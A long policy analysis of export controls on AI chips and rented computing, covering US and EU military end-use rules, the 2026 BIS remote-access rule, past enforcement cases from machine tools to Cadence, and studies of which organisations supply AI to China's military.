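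The article defines military end use as building an item into military goods; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods; or using unfinished products in a factory that makes them. Unlike the American definition, it doesn't mention operating military goods. A server that plans supply runs for warships might therefore count as supporting military hardware under American law but not European law. A server that simulates a warship's hull could qualify under both if a court accepted that it was analytical equipment.

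The embargo condition may matter more. European leaders declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, but in a political statement rather than a binding legal act. The regulation refers to embargoes based on formal decisions, so it is debatable whether the clause covers China. China is not under a United Nations arms embargo either. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests that states expand their military end-use controls to cover more high-risk destinations and users. For now, a European exporter of unlisted AI software to a Chinese defence contractor may face a much weaker rule than an American exporter would.

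### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, the American rules had a large gap around cloud computing. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent the same chips in another country.

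The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and narrowed that gap. Under the new section 744.24, anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre with no such customers later takes on enough of them, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue doing so.

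"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says data centres count together if a network makes them work as one, and advises companies to question how the totals are combined.

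That still allows substantial work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that calculate about as fast as an H200. The same run would take about five months on 750 rented H200s, just below the threshold. Staying below the threshold would slow a company that trains one model after another, but would hardly hinder a laboratory that wants to adapt an existing model for one weapon.

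The main test is where a company is headquartered, not whether its work is military. It counts a Chinese toy company training a chatbot for children towards the threshold, but not an arms manufacturer in a country that Washington trusts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) stated reason is that large amounts of computing power can train models capable of supporting military and intelligence work. This reason concerns what a model could do, regardless of who trains it or why. The approach predates November. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) shows that BIS was already enforcing a headquarters test for sales of the chips themselves.

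This choice gives considerable support to the view that civilian and military users in China can't be separated. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusted exporters to identify military customers, it could have written the rule around them. In an earlier document, BIS said that military-civil fusion makes civilian trade "harder to distinguish" from trade that ends in military hands. But harder does not mean impossible, and the choice has a more practical explanation. A cloud company can easily look up where a customer is headquartered, but it may never learn what the customer's model is for. The rule also aims to hold back Chinese AI companies in general, whether or not they have military ties.

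The concession is only partial, because BIS reviews applications case by case and can still approve a harmless customer and refuse a dangerous one. Its officials, rather than the seller, now have to assess military use.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The same rule contains a rare attempt to divide AI computing by use. It requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend products, but its supplier would need a licence before the company used them to train a general-purpose model.

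This makes some sense, because a recommender system's workload rises and falls with the number of people shopping or scrolling, while a large training run keeps many chips busy together for weeks. A data-centre operator might notice the difference without reading anybody's data. The companies that need recommenders on this scale are also few and well known, so it is easier to ask them questions.

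But the exemption covers a particular use, and the same chips can do other things. If a company needs 2,000 chips for the evening rush and 800 at four in the morning, it could use the other 1,200 to train a different model overnight. That change of use would require a licence, but somebody would have to detect it. Recommenders now also use many of the same methods as language models, so a company could describe the same project as either one. What the exemption allows depends largely on how strictly BIS applies the word "commercial".

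The claim that recommenders are harmless is also weaker than it seems. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule, and a social media recommender determines which posts millions of people see. A method for predicting which video a user will watch could also help an analyst sort intelligence reports by importance. The exemption doesn't prevent substitution either, since a company that rents chips abroad for recommendations may free up chips at home for other uses.

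Still, the exemption is worth having even though somebody could abuse it. Without it, the rule would cover an enormous amount of plainly civilian business for a small gain in security. It should work best when applied to a few large companies that have a lot to lose by lying, and worst as a general way to find out what a chip is being used for.

### A rented server, worked through the rules

Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys several hundred H200s and rents 64 of them to a laboratory at a Chinese university. The laboratory does civilian shipping research and also has a contract to design a hull for the Chinese navy.

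The company can probably buy the chips without a licence, because exporters do not need one for Japan and the company has no Chinese parent. The seller has to consider the laboratory only if it knows about it at the time of sale. The seller may well not know, since cloud companies take on new customers every day.

The 64 rented chips amount to about one million units of processing performance, roughly 8 percent of the threshold. If the data centre's other Chinese customers rent another 500, the total is still below the threshold, so the new rule requires no licence. BIS's older view that renting computing power is not an export would then seem to still apply, and Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing that view without overturning it. Even a university on the Entity List might be able to rent the chips, because nothing has been exported to it.

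The naval contract makes little difference. Designing a warship's hull is a military end use under section 744.21, but that section restricts exports and transfers of items, and the chips have stayed in Japan with the same owner. If the cloud company were American, section 744.6 would forbid it from knowingly assisting a long-range missile programme, but not from helping to design a hull. BIS warned in May 2025 that selling chips to a foreign cloud company might need a licence if the seller knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but that warning would not cover the hull either.

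Now suppose the other Chinese customers rent 700 chips instead of 500. If BIS counts all Chinese customers together, the total passes 760 and the company needs a licence, even if the laboratory has never worked for the navy. The navy contract matters only when officials review the application, as a reason to refuse it.

If the cloud company were in China, the chips would have needed a licence from the start. The terms for H200s in the Federal Register (2026) require the buyer to screen remote users, so the Chinese company would have to discover the naval contract and turn away a paying customer.

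So in the Japanese version, the laboratory's access depends mainly on how many chips its neighbours rent. That is a reasonable way to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can gather abroad, but it identifies military users poorly.

### Published models and foreign-made items

Like the European Union's dual-use regulation, the American rules generally exempt published software, so releasing an open-weight model is not a controlled export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The United States never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the weights category.

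Unpublished models remain subject to the catch-all controls if the exporter knows of a prohibited use. They are harder to control by listing. As SIPRI explains, software is usually controlled only if a list names it or if it is specially designed for a listed item, and a general-purpose model meets neither condition. Sending a model abroad also involves no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why American agencies have imposed so few.

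Section 744.6 can apply even when a model is published, because it restricts what Americans do rather than the model itself. An American engineer who adapts a freely available Chinese model for a Chinese missile programme breaks the law, but a Chinese engineer who does the same work in China does not.

The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict processors manufactured in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster notes that under the November rule a restricted chip stays restricted when built into a foreign server. But a model that a Chinese company trains in China on Chinese chips is normally outside American jurisdiction, as are the chips. If that company gives the model to the PLA, there is no American exporter for BIS to send a letter to.

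## The enforcement record of end-use controls on other goods

American officials enforced end-use rules on machine tools, computers and electronic parts for about thirty years before they applied such rules to AI chips. Cases from those years show what some buyers did after promising civilian use, and how others found out.

### Iraq and the first catch-all rules

In the 1980s export controls relied mainly on lists of goods, and Iraq found ways around them. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors discovered that it had built weapons programmes partly with ordinary industrial equipment from Western companies. Some of this equipment fell just below the specifications that required a licence. Other items were on no list, partly because Iraq was enriching uranium by an electromagnetic method from the 1940s, and the people who wrote the lists had newer methods in mind.

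Worry about such purchases had already led President George H. W. Bush to announce the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990. The Commerce Department wrote the first catch-all rules the following year. *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones 2021) notes that most countries with export controls now have similar rules.

Governments have found it hard to solve the problem by adding items to the control lists instead. Jones describes how Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar countries in 2013 to control intrusion software, which is used for hacking. American companies objected so strongly that the US government withdrew its version of the rule and negotiated broader exemptions in 2017.

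But catch-all rules can fail when an exporter has no suspicions about how a good will be used, because the exporter won't apply for a license and officials may never hear of the sale. *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that officials were finding it increasingly difficult to limit or track unlisted goods useful for cruise missiles and drones.

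### Machine tools for Chinese airliners

In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sold machine tools from a plant in Ohio to CATIC, a state-owned company that bought equipment for both China's military and its civilian aviation industry. The tools had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. In China they were supposed to make parts for 40 airliners at a machining centre that did not yet exist.

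GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) shows that officials saw the risk. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the tools could produce more than the airliners required. Commerce approved the sale anyway, with conditions. CATIC had to promise civilian use in writing and keep the tools in one place until the centre was ready. McDonnell Douglas had to inspect the tools every quarter, and meters would record how long they ran.

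One official objected that the company's inspectors could tell whether a machine was making something other than airliner parts, but not whether that other work was military. Others pointed out that a meter shows how long a machine has run, not what it has made. A cloud provider that bills customers by the hour has much the same problem.

McDonnell Douglas took an inventory in March 1995 and learned that six of the tools had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as civilian goods. One was a large press, already installed in a building designed for it. American diplomats didn't visit, because Beijing objected to such checks. The company asked permission to leave the tools at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and by August 1996 all six were at the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners.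 GAO found that the tools were moved before anyone could misuse them.

Commerce's enforcement office waited six months after the first report to open a formal investigation. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reports that by late 1995 the department had concluded that three Chinese companies "knowingly violated" the rules. The case against the seller, McDonnell Douglas, lasted until November 2001, when the Commerce Department's *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws* (2001) announced a $2.12 million settlement over alleged false statements about the end use and end user. It was the largest fine the law allowed. The Chinese buyers and their American affiliates had already received a $1.32 million penalty and lost their export privileges. McDonnell Douglas had valued the tools at about $5 million, but CATIC had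 linked their sale to an airliner programme reportedly worth $1 billion, so the fine was a small risk by comparison.

The buyer broke its promise, but the licence conditions still helped. The required inspection exposed the diversion within months, and a senior Commerce official said the written promise gave the US government the leverage to get the tools moved. It also helped that a press, unlike software, can only be in one place.

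### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In 1996 the Clinton administration introduced a rule much closer to today's chip controls. For a middle range of fast computers, exporters needed a licence to sell to military or nuclear users in Russia, China and dozens of other countries, but not to civilians there. The exporter had to decide which kind of customer it had.

In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the country's nuclear weapons laboratories had acquired American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons-design laboratories, and said it had understood they were for environmental work. IBM computers had reached the other laboratory, Arzamas-16, through a Russian dealer. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and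 paid about $1.2 million in criminal and civil penalties.

In late 1997, before those pleas, Congress required companies to notify the government of planned sales of such computers to these countries, and told Commerce to check the machines after delivery. So the first attempt to let sellers divide computing power between civilian and military users lasted less than two years in its original form.

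### Cadence and the university with two names

The National University of Defense Technology answers to China's Central Military Commission, so it is a military buyer. BIS put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons simulations. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, kept supplying the university for more than five years afterward.

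The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* explains how the university bought under an alias, Central South CAD Center. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the day it happened. Three months later, the company's head of sales in China asked colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Cadence employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded the software themselves. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) counts at least 59 exports.

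When Cadence ended this business in 2020, it let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely connected chip company that was not yet on the Entity List. An internal review led Cadence to stop selling to Phytium in March 2021, but it did not voluntarily report itself to prosecutors. In July 2025, ten years after the university was listed, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

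The rule failed at Cadence because sales staff, who earned commissions, concealed the buyer's identity from compliance staff. Nobody there had to work out whether a civilian project might have a military use. A laboratory with both civilian and military projects would be harder to catch, because it wouldn't need an alias.

More recent cases also concern named buyers. In early 2026, BIS imposed a series of large penalties over exports to China. Kharon, a compliance-data company, reports that almost all of them involved SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. Proving that a company shipped goods to a listed buyer is easier than proving that it knew what an unlisted buyer would do with them.

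### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators could take apart captured and crashed weapons. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Many were common parts that exporters could have sold to Russia without a licence before the invasion, so finding a foreign chip in a Russian missile does not prove that anyone violated export controls.

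Some later buyers did falsely claim that their purchases were for civilian use. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, used shell companies to obtain American micro-displays suitable for rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. Members of the scheme said the displays were for electron microscopes used in medical research. An American court sentenced Marchenko to three years in prison in 2024.

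The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023, found that BIS had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus and closed seven of them. The other 283 had not necessarily failed, because such cases generally take four to five years. A company can therefore supply a war for years before it faces any penalty.

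### Who checks, and how often

BIS can visit a buyer before approving a sale, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as approved. Officials carried out 1,509 of these end-use checks worldwide in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, according to GAO. Over the same period, the number of licence applications they processed rose by 53 percent, to almost 38,000.

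The published figures measure checks against very different totals, so they cannot be compared directly.

| Fiscal years | Exports concerned | Checks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 7,680 licences for "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia | 428 after delivery | 82 percent favourable |
| 2020–2024 | 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong | 642 selected for checking after delivery | 99 left open, of which 23 never took place |
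| 2022–2023 | Exports linked to Russia or Belarus | 676 before or after delivery | 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable, 94 unverified |

The figures for China and Hong Kong come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They work out to about one check for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because the total includes many ordinary goods that nobody would need to inspect. The missed checks are harder to excuse, since BIS had already selected those shipments for a visit. Its managers learned of the missed checks only from the audit. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put a Chinese party on the internal watch list after an unsatisfactory check.

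GAO found in a review of firearms exports that BIS had 11 posts for export control officers abroad in October 2024. Agents also travel from the United States for about two weeks at a time, and diplomats sometimes help. The bureau asked Congress for 18 more officers and almost 200 more enforcement agents for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

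A check can also come long after the shipment. In the Russia audit, one specialist looked for shipments that were 12 months old and another for shipments up to five years old. An AI laboratory could finish many projects in that time. The specialists worked largely by hand, with spreadsheets, and most did not seem to know about or use the bureau's guide to choosing high-risk shipments.

A favourable result may also be weak evidence of compliance. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found that officials had given 62 favourable ratings without seeing the goods. Some visited the importer's office instead of the place where the goods were in use. In Russia, all but one of the thermal cameras in a shipment were elsewhere, but agents approved the shipment because the company said it was following the rules. Only five of the 25 foreign companies that GAO visited had a copy of the conditions they were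 supposed to obey.

The same review surveyed the agents who made these visits. About two-thirds said it was easy to judge compliance for computers and machine tools, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, including software. An AI server belongs in both groups because the machine is easy to find but what it runs is hard to see. Better training may narrow the gap. In 2003 Commerce trained a team of engineers for a day on some chipmaking tools before they inspected the tools in China, and the engineers established that the buyer had complied with its licence.

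### Access inside China

American inspectors need China's permission to check how exported goods are used there. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1995 review of missile technology, concluded that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that American exports to China were kept from sensitive users. Commerce and State Department officials agreed.

In 2004 the two governments signed an understanding that set procedures for visits and allowed more of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that checks on chipmaking equipment were still limited. From 2002 to 2007 Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials, and 903 of them required a later check. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many checks took place, arguing that the figure would help people evade the rules. In October 2007 China's commerce ministry barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign export-control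 inspections without its permission.

That same month BIS approved the first five "validated end-users", Chinese companies that could receive certain goods without individual licences because they had a good record of civilian use. They had to accept visits, but the two governments had not agreed how these would work. One was SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List thirteen years later, citing its ties to China's military industry. SMIC may not have deceived anyone in 2007, since a company's customers can change. But chipmaking equipment lasts for years, and a company's past record is weak evidence of whom it will supply later.

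Washington has since used access to its goods as leverage. In October 2022 BIS warned that it would restrict foreign buyers whose governments prevented checks. The number of checks selected for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 the next year. China was lifting its pandemic restrictions at the same time, so the threat doesn't explain the whole increase. The threat could work only on buyers who still wanted American goods.

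### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a poor sample of all sales because they leave out buyers who kept their promises and buyers who broke them without getting caught. Nobody counts the orders that suppliers refused, or that a military laboratory never placed because it expected a refusal. GAO accepted in 2004 that checks might deter some misuse, but did not estimate how much.

The way these cases were discovered suggests that others went undetected. A company's inventory revealed the machine tools, a minister's announcement revealed the Russian computers, and wreckage revealed the electronics. Commerce officials told GAO in its 2004 review that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check. Diverted AI chips would probably be harder to discover, because a drone's wreckage doesn't contain the chips used to train its software.

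There is better evidence that controls raise costs. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from financial sanctions, and Russia still obtained enough parts to keep building weapons. But a rule that raises a buyer's costs this much does some good even if it doesn't stop any particular shipment.

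### The end of the civilian exception in 2020

Until June 2020, American exporters could send certain controlled goods to civilians in China, Russia and several other countries without applying for a licence, provided they satisfied themselves that both the buyer and the intended use were civilian. BIS abolished this exception, known as CIV, because countries of concern were increasingly integrating civilian and military technology, in China's case through military-civil fusion. On the day it announced the change, BIS also extended its military end-use rule for China to cover military end users.

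Exporters could still apply to the bureau for a licence to sell to civilian buyers, but officials instead of sellers now judged whether a buyer was civilian.

The evidence on enforcement is mixed. An inspector general's report summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* found that BIS's licensing process adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports that could help China's military, but that BIS had not minimised the risk of controlled technology and software reaching China without authorisation. In 2025, GAO reported that officials at the Defense, Energy and State departments who help review applications did not have ready access to all of BIS's information about foreign buyers.

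### China's controls on American military users

China has tried to impose a similar division on American buyers. American manufacturers depend on China for many minerals, including rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets for both electric cars and missiles. In December 2024 Beijing prohibited exports of dual-use goods to American military users and for military purposes. It also stopped all sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the general ban on those three metals for about a year, but kept the ban on exports to military users.

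On 22 June 2026 China's commerce ministry barred ten American companies from receiving Chinese dual-use goods. The ban also applies to anyone outside China who passes Chinese-made dual-use goods on to them, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, and Hsiao's *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (2026). A supplier with a special need can ask the ministry for approval.

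The list includes drone makers and Oshkosh Defense, which builds military vehicles, but also MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which want to build an American supply of rare earths and magnets. MP Materials has civilian customers such as General Motors, and the Pentagon is a major shareholder. Beijing therefore faced the same difficulty as BIS does with a university that has a few navy contracts, and it too barred the whole organisation. It may have had other motives. A ministry spokesperson called the move a response to Washington's expansion of its own list of alleged Chinese military companies, and listing two would-be competitors could help China's producers.

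Rare-earth licensing provides clearer evidence of harm to civilians. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets, and officials wanted to know who would use them and for what. Magnet exports fell sharply while applications were pending. In May, Ford closed a Chicago SUV factory for a week because it lacked magnets. In June, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that China had granted licences to American and European suppliers before trade talks. The timing makes it hard to say how much of the delay came from checking end users and how much from bargaining over tariffs.

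Goods get past China's export controls too. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. The trade data suggest that Chinese antimony was still reaching American buyers through third countries, but they don't show whether any of it went to arms manufacturers.

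## Who supplies AI to China's military

The PLA publishes notices naming the winners of many of its contracts. These are a better guide to who does military work than enforcement cases, which cover only the buyers who got caught. McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024, and they know of no larger collection in a public study. The notices show which organisations an exporter would have to avoid if it wanted no customers who sell AI to the PLA, but not which chips those organisations use or where they got them.

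### How the researchers identified suppliers

The team searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then classified each notice twice, first by checking its title for a second set of keywords and then by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to compare the notice with a written definition. A person resolved any disagreements. The team used the same model to extract the winner, the bidders and the price, and checked a sample by hand.

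The definition was broad, covering anything that might involve AI software, equipment that could run it, or the collection and labelling of data, so drones and simulators counted as well as language models. It excluded medical projects, so the PLA Air Force Medical University's request for chips to study medical AI would not have counted.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The team studied the 338 that won two or more, using their websites and business registrations, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one. It divided the 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership. These vendors aren't necessarily fully private. Two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in one of them, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, and the researchers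 expect that many others have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The notices don't include classified contracts, so the most sensitive work is probably missing too. The sums are also small compared with China's military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. About three-quarters of the notices give a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years.

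### State companies, start-ups and universities

| | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But they received only about a quarter of the $387 million disclosed for the three groups. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence conglomerate, won 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more.

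Most of these newcomers are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. Many openly serve both civilian and military customers. JOUAV, which won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment, advertises customers in 40 countries. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, describes a similar company, DataExa, whose customers include the Chinese military, the central bank and the telephone company China Mobile. DataExa could truthfully tell a chip seller that it wanted servers for banking software.

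Civilian and military work are just as mixed at universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, an internationally known centre of AI research under no direct military control, won 15 contracts. In January 2024 its researchers published a study of "kill webs", networks of weapons that AI would adjust during a sea battle. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that six days later the military announced a contract with the university to develop the idea.

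Some of the other universities would pass a normal background check. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, and exporters and research offices can consult its ratings. Of the 51 universities with two or more contracts, 29 had a "high" or "very high" risk rating, 14 had "medium" or "low", and eight had no rating. East China Normal University, rated low-risk, won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which had no rating, won one for a hardware prototype to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

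McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were under no US sanctions. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) took this as a sign that China is "working to trick consumers around the world" into funding its military. McFaul's study has no evidence of such a plan, and the researchers could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the growth in new suppliers, which may simply reflect young companies looking for customers.

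A wide supplier base isn't new either. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study published in 2021, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent, or about 22, were listed under US export control or sanctions regimes. Some unlisted suppliers made a business of buying foreign components and reselling them to sanctioned defence companies. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether the military's dependence on private companies grew in between. *Harnessed Lightning* also estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. If that is roughly right, the prices in the later study's notices cover only a small part of the total.

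### What the military asks for

Award notices reveal little about what the PLA intends to do with its purchases, but the requests for proposals it publishes before choosing a supplier reveal much more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years. It concentrates on intelligence, communications, cyber operations and command, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later work.

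The PLA wanted software to find submarines in sonar data, to combine satellite and drone images of a target, and to predict social unrest from news and social media. One request described a library of fake video and audio in at least ten languages. Others were for base security, including one for more than 1,000 cameras and 130 pairs of translation glasses. A few were for Nvidia chips or DeepSeek's models. None was for a major weapons system. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects some to fail. The requests don't show whether any of the resulting systems worked.

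Much of this work would look civilian if the buyer were not the PLA. The PLA repeatedly asked for models to predict weather, tides and fog at sea. Probasco and colleagues point out that software that tracks migrating fish has a lot in common with software that tracks underwater vehicles. They found it difficult or impossible to tell whether a maritime request was for research, safety or combat, and assumed a military purpose because the request came from the PLA. A chip exporter often doesn't know that the PLA is involved, because it sells to the contractor, which may look like any other company that works on ocean data.

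### How much of the trade a list could cover

If the purpose of the work is hard to recognise, officials can try listing the organisations that do it. How well that works depends on what share of the contracts goes to a few organisations. Suppose BIS had known in advance who would win the 2,857 contracts and had put the most frequent winners on the Entity List first.

| Organisations on the list | Share of contracts covered | Contracts covered by each organisation added |
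|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 23% | About 26 |
| Top 174 | 45% | About 4 |
| Top 338 | 57% | 2 |
| All 1,560 | 100% | 1 |

McFaul and colleagues give the first two percentages. The third follows by subtraction, because the other 1,222 organisations won one contract each, or 43 percent of the total. A list of 25 organisations covers nearly a quarter of the contracts, and adding another 149 covers about as much again. Each further organisation adds only one or two contracts.

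A short list of suppliers covers a larger share of the contracts' value than of their number, because state companies win the largest contracts. The 40 state-owned enterprises account for about 45 percent of the money disclosed. BIS has already listed many of the obvious candidates, including several CETC institutes and universities such as Beihang, so it probably has much of the benefit of a short list.

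These figures are upper limits on what a list can achieve, because a listed organisation can still work for the PLA. BIS put CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering on the Entity List in December 2022, citing its part in acquiring and developing AI chips for the military. Over the next two years the institute won at least five AI contracts, one worth $5.1 million. The listing may have forced it to use worse hardware, but the notices don't show whether it did.

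Longer lists also restrict more civilian work. If BIS listed every winner, a university with thousands of students could need licences for its American equipment because one laboratory had sold the PLA one piece of software. BIS can reduce the damage by limiting an entry to certain items, but officials would still have to judge hundreds of organisations on very little evidence.

### Subsidiaries and new companies

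A list starts to go out of date as soon as officials publish it. The 1,560 winners bid under 1,747 names. The researchers counted 439 repeat winners before merging subsidiaries with their parent organisations, and 338 afterwards. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 44 affiliates that bid for contracts. If BIS treats each name separately, it needs a longer list to cover the same organisations. Its suspended 50 percent ownership rule was meant to solve this problem.

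Even that rule might not cover iFlytek Digital. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, has been on the Entity List since 2019. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The ownership rule wouldn't automatically cover a company owned by a listed organisation's managers, so BIS would have to list iFlytek Digital separately.

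New companies are another problem. The policy analyst Charles Sun argues in QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a reprint from The Diplomat, that the owner of a small company can dissolve it after a listing and register the same team under another name. A state conglomerate can't do this as easily. Nobody has measured how quickly contracts move to unlisted names, but suppose that the 25 largest suppliers keep their names and that each year a fifth of the other listed organisations' remaining contracts pass to unlisted ones. The share of contracts covered by the list of 174 would then fall from 45 percent to 41 percent after one year and 34 percent after three.

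The PLA's own rules may slow down companies that re-register to escape an American listing. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests, though not all, require bidders to have operated for at least three years. A re-registered company would be ineligible for those contracts until it had operated that long under its new name, unless its owners already had another company that qualified. The PLA can also ban people along with their company. In February 2026 it banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person company with classified clearance, from military procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent, so they could not simply start again under another name.

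An exporter could skip the list and search the award notices. A recent PLA contract would be a strong red flag under the catch-all rules, and the notices identify small suppliers that BIS has never heard of. But this works only while Beijing keeps publishing the notices. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and Sun notes that China has already restricted foreign access to company registration databases.

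### How well fusion works

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about military-civil fusion from these contracts. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, writing for CNAS in 2021, thought the PLA was still largely cut off from China's commercial technology sector. State conglomerates protected their monopolies, licensing and secrecy rules kept private companies out, and many of those companies could earn more from civilian customers. In 2016, only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate required to develop or produce advanced weapons systems. Chinese experts put the share of private high-tech companies doing defence work at less than 1 percent in 2010 and only 2 percent in 2019.

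This is consistent with a supplier base that is nearly three-quarters nontraditional vendors, because the two figures measure different things. If a country had 100,000 private technology companies and 2 percent did defence work, those 2,000 could easily outnumber the state firms among the military's suppliers, while the other 98,000 did no defence work at all. The award notices can't show how many companies do no defence work, because they record only the companies that bid.

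The contract notices contain some evidence that newcomers can compete. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, compared with 63 percent for state companies. Those rates are surprisingly close for a sector known for favouring state companies. But each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders, so the comparison leaves out companies that fared worse or didn't think it worth bidding.

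The largest weapons contracts are also a different market. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, and McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. Tengden's founder had been a senior designer at a state aircraft institute and worked on two fighter jets, so even this exception depended on experience from the old defence industry.

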